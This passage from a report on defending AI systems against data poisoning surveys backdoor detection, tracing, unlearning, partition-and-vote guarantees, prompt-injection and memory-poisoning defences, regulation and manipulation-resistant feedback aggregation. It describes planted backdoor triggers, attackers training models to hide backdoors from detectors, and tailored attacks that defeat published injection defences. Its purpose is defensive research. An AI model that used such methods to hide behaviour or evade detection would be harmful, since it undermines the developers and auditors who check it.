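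Another reply is that developers already decide what to leave out of training data. If they ignore who produced the text, whoever publishes the most has more influence over what the data contains. This is a good reason to have some policy on propaganda sites, though not necessarily a blacklist.

An assistant that searches the web can name a state source and add context, which GDI accepts as an alternative to excluding the source. A user who asks for Russia's position needs Russian sources, so labelling is usually better than exclusion when the assistant is answering a question. The case for exclusion is stronger in pretraining, because the model may later repeat a claim without any sign of where it came from.

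### Tracing an answer to training documents

If a model gives a suspicious answer, its developer can try to find the documents responsible. The direct way is to retrain the model without each document in turn and see what changes, which is far too expensive. As *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The usual approximation for a document *m* is:

influence ≈ −(∇*f*)ᵀ (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹ ∇*L*ₘ

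Here ∇*L*ₘ describes how the model's error on the document changes with each parameter, and ∇*f* describes how the probability of the answer changes. The matrix *G* adjusts for some parameters being easier to move than others, and the small number *λ* keeps the calculation stable. A large positive result means that training more on the document would make the answer more likely.

*SocialHarmBench* (2025) uses an approximation of this kind to link harmful answers on political subjects to particular passages in the pretraining data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation and applies it to models fine-tuned on backdoors and false facts. For each document, the method needs only one backward pass, the calculation that determines how to adjust a model's parameters during training, and it can then highlight the words that mattered most. Running a backward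 pass on every document in a web collection would still take roughly as much computation as training on the collection once, so in practice developers would have to narrow the search first.

Tracing also requires a bad answer to start from, and a backdoored model won't give one until someone finds the trigger. Tracing is poorly suited to a shift in a model's stance, because thousands of articles may each have contributed a little.

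Developers who find the poison can retrain without it or adjust the parameters, which researchers call unlearning. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on image classifiers and found that its success varied significantly with the type of attack, even though the researchers knew which images were poisoned. Schoepf and Foster point out in *Potion* (2024) that even retraining from scratch fails if the developer has found only some of the poison, because the rest restores the backdoor. For example, if an attacker plants 1,000 documents and the developer removes 700, the remaining 300 still exceed the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

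### Searching a finished model for backdoors

A company that uses someone else's model usually can't see the training data. Microsoft developed a scanner for such cases and announced it in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise poisoned examples. It has the model generate text, collects strings that recur, and ranks them by whether they change the model's attention and output in ways typical of triggers. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or what it does.

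According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The Hacker News (2026) repeated Microsoft's claim of a low false-positive rate. Thirteen models are too few to establish that, because a scanner with a false-positive rate of up to about 20% could plausibly raise no false alarms on them. At a 20% rate, scanning 10,000 clean models would produce about 2,000 false alarms.

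Microsoft's scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested only the scanner's sampling step, using short texts, on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison of methods, using about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes a defender who has the model and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. The simplest method worked best. The researchers added about 24,000 random tokens to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often they set off the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in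 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so a real defender could do worse.

High-scoring tokens can also be false leads, because some strings make a model misbehave even though nobody planted them. In one model, 97% of random candidates made a safety classifier label harmful requests as safe, so the trigger's top ranking was not evidence that it had been planted. Three methods that built a trigger by gradual optimisation found only unplanted strings.

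One of the attacks made models hostile whenever a user discussed Elon Musk, with no trigger word for a tester to find. The strongest version for each model succeeded in 55% to 100% of the relevant answers. A tester who didn't already suspect that subject would have no reason to ask about it.

Attackers can also train a model to hide its backdoor. Hughes and colleagues did this by keeping the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts close to the original's, which should mislead detectors that look for differences. Excluding the largest models tested, which lost much of their general ability, the backdoor for negative answers still worked about 68% of the time. The backdoor for harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the disguise. These results show that hiding a backdoor can weaken it, but the researchers did not report whether detectors missed the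 hidden backdoors.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a method that searches for triggers in a model's parameters without running the model. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. It still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker avoided changing the layers the method reads, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker retrained those layers on clean data. Khilar also found two ways to break the method, one of which was to train the model to suppress the signal. In eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the model, but the final ranking put other tokens ahead of it.

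A simpler approach is to question the model. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models about their preferences, another model flagged them as suspicious every time, but it also flagged a clean model 30% of the time. The questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. They can prune a model, deleting parts of it in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer parts than the model's general abilities do. In the *ToxScreen* experiments, removing half of the attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a text, cut the success rate of harmful-request backdoors from about 21% to 10%. The models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But when the researchers removed 90% of a model, the backdoor for negative answers became stronger, while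 the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. Ordinary clean training weakens some backdoors, but slowly. Training on examples that contradict the planted behaviour is faster, but developers must know what that behaviour is.

### A guarantee from partition and vote

None of these methods guarantees that an attack will fail. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that guarantees this for up to a fixed number of poisoned items. The method splits the training data into groups, trains a separate model on each, and takes the answer that gets the most votes.

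A hash of each item determines its group. With 101 groups, the developer can divide the hash by 101 and use the remainder as the group number. Because the hash depends only on the item, adding one item can't move any others to a different group. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged group always produces the same model. One inserted item can then affect only one model, however cleverly the attacker designs it.

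Suppose the 101 models vote on whether to recommend a product, and 70 say yes and 31 say no. At worst, each poisoned document turns one yes into a no, which reduces the lead by two. The number of documents the vote can tolerate is therefore:

(70 − 31) / 2 = 19.5, rounded down to 19

With 19 poisoned documents the result is at worst 51 to 50, and with 20 it could be 50 to 51. Altering an existing document counts as removing one and inserting another, which can affect two groups, so the vote tolerates only nine altered documents.

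The guarantee covers stance shifts as well as backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that it covers a backdoor only if the trigger doesn't already work on a clean model. On a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of their test images even if an attacker inserted or deleted more than 500 training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour images, they could tolerate only nine such changes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by giving each piece of data to several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, these methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible, so there may be little room for much better guarantees.

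The method is impractical for large language models, which need enormous amounts of text. To guarantee an answer against 250 inserted documents, the winning answer would need a lead of 500 votes. If the votes split in a ratio of 70 to 31, that would take about 1,300 models. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them would leave each with 200 million, far too few for a capable assistant. Every question would also have to go to all 1,300 models. Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so there may be no majority to count. The guarantee also does not cover state-controlled news that is common enough to appear in every group.

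### Defences while the assistant answers

Developers try to counter prompt injection by helping the model separate instructions from retrieved text. They mark that text, repeat the user's request after it, or train the model to ignore commands inside it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or users' attempts to get forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

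The attackers in these tests had ample computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model. Someone who plants a web page may have fewer chances to refine the attack, so these rates are a worst case. Even so, a developer shouldn't rely on the model alone to reject hidden commands. A rule enforced outside the model, such as requiring the user's approval for any payment, still works if the model follows a hidden command.

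Even perfect separation would not stop a false claim that contains no command, such as Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking.

To counter memory poisoning, Microsoft lets Copilot users see and delete what the assistant has saved about them, or switch memory off. It also filters suspicious prompts and separates users' instructions from outside content. Separation is less helpful against "Summarize with AI" buttons, whose instructions look like the user's own. An assistant could treat any text that arrives through a link as untrusted and ask before saving it. Microsoft advises security teams to search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", but a company can easily reword its prompt to avoid them. If users check it, visible memory is a more reliable defence, because a planted note has to be stored there to work.

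When a web page makes a false claim, an assistant can state who made the claim and whether any independent source has confirmed it. GDI's comparison of two models suggests this matters more than keeping the assistant away from bad sources. Claude read more high-risk Russian sites than Mistral, but was much more likely to question their claims. This information has to appear in the answer itself, because few users open the sources.

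In a data void, the assistant can decline to answer, for instance by refusing to state a claim as fact unless two independent sources confirm it. Under that rule, it would not have told anyone that Russia had captured Volnoye, because all the reports came from one ministry. But the rule would also stop it from confirming some true claims, such as the first report of an accident or the battery life of a new company's only product. Independence is also hard to check automatically, as the eight fake expert reviews of the Apollo-9 wristband show.

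### Asking more than one assistant

Consulting several assistants helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three assistants each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer that all three agree on has about a 0.14% chance of being wrong.

Now suppose that all three assistants repeat the same planted text in 8% of cases. Their other errors are independent, and each assistant's total error rate is still 10%. When all three agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 8.5%, hardly better than the 10% from asking one. The user can't tell from three matching answers which case applies.

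Assistants probably share many sources. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies all the documents in two open training collections, DCLM and FineWeb, and 97% of those available for a third, Dolma 3. Commercial developers keep their data secret, but all nine commercial models in the 2026 audit of state media influence showed the same kind of gap between Chinese and English answers. In GDI's test, Claude and Mistral repeated contested claims at nearly the same rate. A second assistant may therefore offer little protection in a data void, although the similar rates don't prove that the two used the same pages.

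Disagreement between AI assistants is more informative than agreement, because at least one of them must be wrong. When they agree, a user can learn more by checking a source that doesn't depend on the same web pages, such as a product's safety certificate or someone who owns the product.

### Which aims the defences address

Backdoors have the most specialised defences, and a tester can define what a backdoored model should have done. Stance shifts are the hardest to counter because people disagree about what a neutral answer on a war or a border would be. The table covers the four aims: making a model unreliable, planting a backdoor, shifting its stance and steering one recommendation.

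| Defence | Aims it can help against | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | All four | Text poisoned before the maintainer published it |
| Quality filters and rewriting | Unreliability, some backdoors | Fluent falsehoods |
| Exclusion lists | Stance shifts, recommendations | Copies on unlisted sites |
| Tracing to training documents | All four, once someone notices a bad answer | Influence spread over many documents |
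| Backdoor searches and pruning | Backdoors | Triggers that are not fixed words |
| Partition and vote | All four, up to a fixed number of items | Impractical for large language models |
| Separating instructions from retrieved text | Recommendations, unreliability caused by hidden commands | False claims without commands |
| Visible memory | Recommendations and stance shifts planted as notes | Users who never look |
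| Source labels and abstaining | Stance shifts and recommendations that arrive through retrieval | Claims learned in training |
| Several advisers | All four, if the attack reached only one of them | Shared data |

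## What would make manipulation pay less?

Technical defences miss many fluent falsehoods, so it also matters how much anyone gains by writing them. The manufacturer in the earlier blood-pressure example made $700,000 a month before any fine. If regulators have a 5% chance of catching it each month, the fine that would cancel this gain is:

$700,000 / 0.05 = $14 million

If the chance of being penalized were 20%, a penalty of $3.5 million would be enough to deter manipulation. A firm with assets in the regulator's country has to take such a penalty seriously, but a foreign government can ignore it because nobody can make it pay. The government will respond only to measures that make its campaign more expensive or less effective.

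### EU duties on developers

The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning by name. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to include, "where appropriate", measures against attempts to manipulate their training data, tampering with pretrained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. The duty falls on the company that provides the system. *Recital 76*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, confirms this and treats the attacker only as a threat to guard against.

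Most AI advisers fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the category covers uses such as recruitment, credit checks, insurance pricing and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. AI inside a blood-pressure monitor might therefore qualify, but a chatbot that recommends the monitor generally would not.

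Nobody has enforced Article 15 because it does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

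Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Since August 2025, their developers have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's template, the summary lists the largest 10% of the web domains a developer scraped. This list could show whether a known propaganda site was a major source, but not whether its text arrived through other sites. Article 55, which *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses, also requires developers of the most powerful models to ensure adequate cybersecurity, but it does not mention poisoning.

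The Commission gained powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A few days before it gained these powers, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

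Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to cause significant harm, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. This could apply to a company that secretly sold places in its assistant's answers, but it is a poor fit for an outsider who only publishes web pages. Article 50 requires AI-generated content to carry a machine-readable mark, and since 2 December 2026 this has covered older generative systems too. Crawlers could use these marks to spot mass-produced articles, but a propagandist could avoid the marks by using a system that doesn't add them, and a mark doesn't show who paid for an article.

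### Laws that reach the manipulator

US law already bans companies from deceiving buyers, under the Federal Trade Commission Act. The FTC's rule on reviews, in effect since October 2024, also bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and bars companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. If someone sold the Apollo-9 wristband in the United States with invented expert reviews, the rule would cover the seller. The law is less settled for companies that supply the writing tools. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write detailed fake reviews, but it set the order aside a year later.

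Israel's contractors disclosed their websites aimed at chatbots under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires disclosure but doesn't ban such campaigns, and an operator in Moscow doesn't have to register. Criminal penalties for hiding such work became less likely in February 2025, when the Justice Department limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

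Since March 2022, EU sanctions have barred companies from broadcasting RT and Sputnik or helping others to do so, and the EU has since extended the ban to more Russian outlets. Internet providers blocked sites and search engines removed results. It is unsettled whether a chatbot breaks the ban by quoting RT, and ISD's 2025 test still found chatbots citing Russian state sources. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 domains that belonged to the Russian campaign Doppelgänger. Seizing a domain destroys whatever search ranking the site had built up, although the operators can register new domains.

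China's internet regulator has made "AI data poisoning" a target of a national campaign, the *Beijing Youth Daily* reports. Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association told the newspaper that existing laws already give authorities some basis for acting. The advertising law covers false or disguised advertisements, and the unfair-competition law covers misleading users and maligning rivals.

However, authorities have pursued few cases. The former prosecutor Fu Zhong said that the legal boundary is clear, but that investigators need to understand law, publicity and platforms together, which local officials are still learning to do. Evidence is also hard to gather, because one planted article may look like ordinary marketing until an investigator finds the rest of the batch, and by then the AI's answer may have changed. When something goes wrong, the brand can blame its GEO firm, the firm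 can call its work optimisation, and the AI company can say that it only collected what was online.

The table compares what these rules could do to a firm and to a foreign state:

| Rule | Who must comply | Effect on a manipulating firm | Effect on a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Indirect, through better defences from December 2027 | Also indirect |
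| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Indirect, if summaries expose its sites | Also indirect |
| EU media sanctions | Companies that could carry the content | None | Cuts off named outlets, but not every copy |
| US rules on deception | Sellers and those who help them | Fines and court orders | Little |
| Foreign agents act | People in the US working for foreign governments | None, unless a government hires it | Exposes US contractors |
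| Chinese advertising and competition law | Brands and GEO firms | Penalties, though cases are few | Little outside China |

### Guidance on where data comes from

Official guidance concentrates on the developer's records. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued a joint information sheet on AI data security. It recommends using reliable sources, logging each dataset's origin in a signed record that nobody can alter without detection, and checking hashes before training. It also discusses the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues described, which use expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits. NIST's 2025 taxonomy likewise recommends that publishers of web datasets supply hashes and that anyone who downloads the data check those hashes.

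Neither document is binding or carries a penalty. They could still gain some force if a customer's contract required the recommended records, or if a court asked whether a developer had taken ordinary precautions. A data supplier that sold poisoned examples could then lose its customers. That risk would deter a firm, but the records would not deter a state that openly publishes propaganda on its own sites, because it isn't concealing its role.

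### Platform rules

A search company can punish manipulators faster than a court can. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies apply to AI-generated answers in its search engine, as PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports. The clarification added no prohibitions, but it settled a doubt about whether the existing ones covered those answers.

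Google now counts attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam, and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from results. Its existing rules also prohibit mass-produced pages that add no value for readers, hidden text, and expired domains bought to exploit their old reputation, all tactics that manipulators use on AI systems.

Google also restricts outside content that appears on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. This could cover some articles that GEO firms pay news sites to run, though the policy allows advertising features meant for the site's own readers. Sanctions that Google's staff impose under this rule don't affect results shown in the European Economic Area, so a GEO firm with customers in Germany has less to fear from it than one with customers in Canada.

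An established retailer that loses its place in Google's results could lose far more than it gained from a few AI recommendations. A company or state that manipulates answers through disposable sites loses little. The policy still reduces the number of answers that those sites can influence, even if nobody knows who runs them. But it applies only to Google Search, so a page that Google removes may still reach another company's assistant.

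Platforms must also decide how much slant to tolerate. Search Engine Journal proposes a scale that runs from evidence an assistant can check, through visible but slanted pages, to hidden instructions that the user never agreed to. Hidden instructions are the easiest to ban, because a reviewer only has to find them. Slanted pages are harder. The journal relays a report that Shopify publishes dozens of lists of the best software for online shops and ranks its own first in all of them, and that ChatGPT then cites those lists when it recommends Shopify. A rule against hidden influence would miss these lists, because they openly come from Shopify.

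AI assistants in China have begun to rank sources by official standing. Zhang told the *Beijing Youth Daily* that DeepSeek relies most on government sites, registered brand sites, authoritative reports and central media, and treats personal accounts without a news licence as high-risk. Some Chinese news professionals and academics want the internet regulator to go further and issue a list of approved sources. A list would make planting articles more expensive, since the cheapest outlets would no longer work. But it would also give Chinese state media even more influence over the answers, and GEO firms already pay licensed news sites to carry their material. Wang Sheng welcomed the trend as good for the media, though his employer, People's Daily Online, would benefit from it.

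### Disclosure, loyalty, liability and audits

Economists often propose that advisers disclose who pays them. In theory, this helps most when clients learn the size of the bias, because they can then subtract it, as with the models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested. A label such as "the manufacturer paid for this ranking" gives only the direction of the bias. Inderst and Ottaviani, who studied human advisers, also warn that requiring advisers to disclose commissions, or capping those commissions, can leave clients worse off.

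An AI adviser also has to repeat a web page's label in its answer for users to see it. Perplexity and Copilot, for example, left out the legal notice on one of Clock Tower X's sites. Lawmakers could require publishers to make such notices machine-readable and AI companies to repeat them. Fines would give firms a reason to comply. But a hostile state would leave the label off, and its unlabelled pages might then look more independent than honestly labelled ones.

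A duty of loyalty would oblige the company that runs an adviser to put the user's interests first, much as a trustee must. It would forbid the company from secretly selling places in its answers. Outsiders who plant pages owe the user nothing, so the duty would affect them only if it also required the company to take reasonable care against manipulation. Even a loyal company can face a conflict, for example if its agents act for both the buyer and the seller of a used car, because every dollar one agent wins comes from the other's client.

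Liability can make the company take that care. In the blood-pressure example, users lost $600,000 a month. If the AI company had to compensate them, any defence that prevented the whole loss and cost less than that would save it money. This is one of the few legal measures that can work against foreign states as well as local firms, because it doesn't depend on who the manipulator is. Honda and colleagues' finding that firms respond to stricter adviser liability by paying bigger bonuses is less of a worry here, because someone who plants a page pays the AI company nothing.

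Liability also has drawbacks. A company that must pay for every bad recommendation may suggest only famous brands, or refuse to answer. That would hurt honest newcomers, which already struggle to appear in AI answers. Liability also works poorly against political manipulation, since a court can't easily set damages for a false belief about a border dispute.

Independent audits would make manipulation easier to catch, but they would have to test many answers. By the earlier calculation, an auditor would need about 16,800 answers to have a good chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point shift on one question, so checking 1,000 products with one question each would take 16.8 million. The auditor would also have to keep the questions secret, or companies would prepare for them. An auditor with access to an AI company's contracts and search logs could look for suspicious payments and sources directly.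 This would raise a firm's chance of being penalized, but a foreign state would lose only the influence that the AI company removed after reading the audit.

### A rule that gives no reason to exaggerate

Some of the data that shapes an assistant comes from asking people for their opinions. The developer chooses how to combine those opinions, and some methods remove the incentive to misstate them. A method is called strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by lying.

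Suppose five people say how cautious an assistant's medical advice should be, from 0 to 10. They actually want 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and each prefers a result closer to their own number. If the developer takes the mean, honest answers give 5. The person who wants 8 can raise the mean to 5.4 by reporting 10.

If the developer takes the median, the middle answer, the result is 5 whether that person says 8 or 10. They can move it only by reporting something below 5. If they say 3, the answers become 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the median falls to 4, which is further from what they want. The same holds in reverse for the people at the low end, and the person in the middle already has their ideal result, so nobody gains by lying.

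The median does not reflect how strongly people feel, and it protects only against false reports by people entitled to vote. Suppose 100 people answer honestly and a manipulator adds 20 fake accounts that all say 10. The median moves up from about the 50th to about the 60th lowest honest answer. With more than 100 fake accounts, the manipulator controls the result completely. The method therefore needs a check on who takes part.

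### Honest feedback in training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training, people called labellers compare pairs of answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that labellers have reasons to misreport their preferences once they understand how the developer combines their choices. Earlier work found that common methods of combining them behave like a Borda count, an election in which each option earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. A voter in such an election can help a favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, whatever they really think of that rival.

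*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proved that two existing methods are open to this kind of manipulation. In one of them, a single dishonest labeller can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care intensely about a feature that actually matters to nobody.

They also proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* labellers can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction. With ten labellers, that is 10%. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which shows that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can produce terrible results for everyone else.

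Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each relevant feature of the model's behaviour independently. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. To allow for errors in the estimates, it then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable plausible values. A labeller can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain shrinks in proportion to:

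√(*d*/*n*)

Here *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The loss in average satisfaction has a limit of roughly:

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

Adding labellers reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant. The paper's main text reports no experiments.

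Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues study two simpler rules in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). One holds a separate vote between two possible answers to every question a user might ask. The other, random dictatorship, picks one participant by lottery for each question and answers as that person would. A participant's report counts only when the lottery picks them, so lying can't help them. The developer doesn't have to run the lottery, because a single model can match its average results, at least very closely.

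The lottery can do serious harm when a minority has much more at stake. If 99 people slightly prefer an answer that would seriously harm the hundredth, the lottery chooses that answer 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to the loss in the worst case, but they found only limited losses in four sets of real preferences, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (the last from 2,387 people). A developer can also guarantee everyone a minimum level of satisfaction, though this lowers the average. That version uses how strongly people say they feel, which again gives them a reason to exaggerate.

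They also show that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's choices, approaches the same lottery if labellers always choose the answer they prefer, each labeller supplies the same share of the labels on every question, and the training questions match those that users later ask. This is consistent with the finding that existing methods are open to manipulation, because the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues analysed use estimates of how strongly each labeller feels.

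### Paying for accuracy

If the truth eventually comes out, a developer can reward accurate reports. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider drivers who tell a navigation service how likely it is that a road is congested. The median would keep them honest, but it never gives full weight to the most accurate driver. Hao and Duan instead update each driver's weight after road sensors reveal the answer:

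new weight = old weight × (1 − *α* × squared error)

The number *α* sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 60% chance of congestion. If she reports 0.6, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she exaggerates and reports 1, her expected error rises to 0.4. The honest report always has the lowest expected error. Over many rounds, the service's average error also approaches the best single driver's or falls below it.

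The penalty for any one lie is small, though. With 50 drivers and 10,000 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets *α* at about 0.019, so a driver who is completely wrong in one round loses less than 2% of her weight. Someone could report accurately for months and then lie when it matters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a related way to filter feedback from unvetted users, based on known differences in quality between models. A patient manipulator could probably get past that filter too, by judging ordinary answers honestly and lying only about one product.

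Designers can't assume that participants are too unsophisticated to exploit a bad rule. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), AI agents ranked the partners they wanted under several matching systems. One was the Boston mechanism, which fills places using first choices before considering lower ones, and so can reward people who misstate their preferences. Agents that misreported under this system got better matches, but misreporting often backfired under a more complicated system that also allowed manipulation.

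These methods work better on a firm's labellers than on a state's agents. Hao and Duan assume that drivers care only about their influence or pay within the service, which the service can reduce by giving their input less weight. An agent paid by a government to spread one claim may accept that loss. There may also be nothing to check the claim against, since no sensor can measure who owns a disputed territory.

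A strategyproof method removes the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't detect hostile aims. A propagandist who wants the assistant to praise a government can honestly report that preference. Under random dictatorship, a group that holds 2% of the weight gets its way on about 2% of contested questions, which limits the damage without preventing it. A state could increase its share by recruiting more labellers, so the developer still has to control who takes part. The developer can't do that on the open web, where anyone can publish another million pages without registering.
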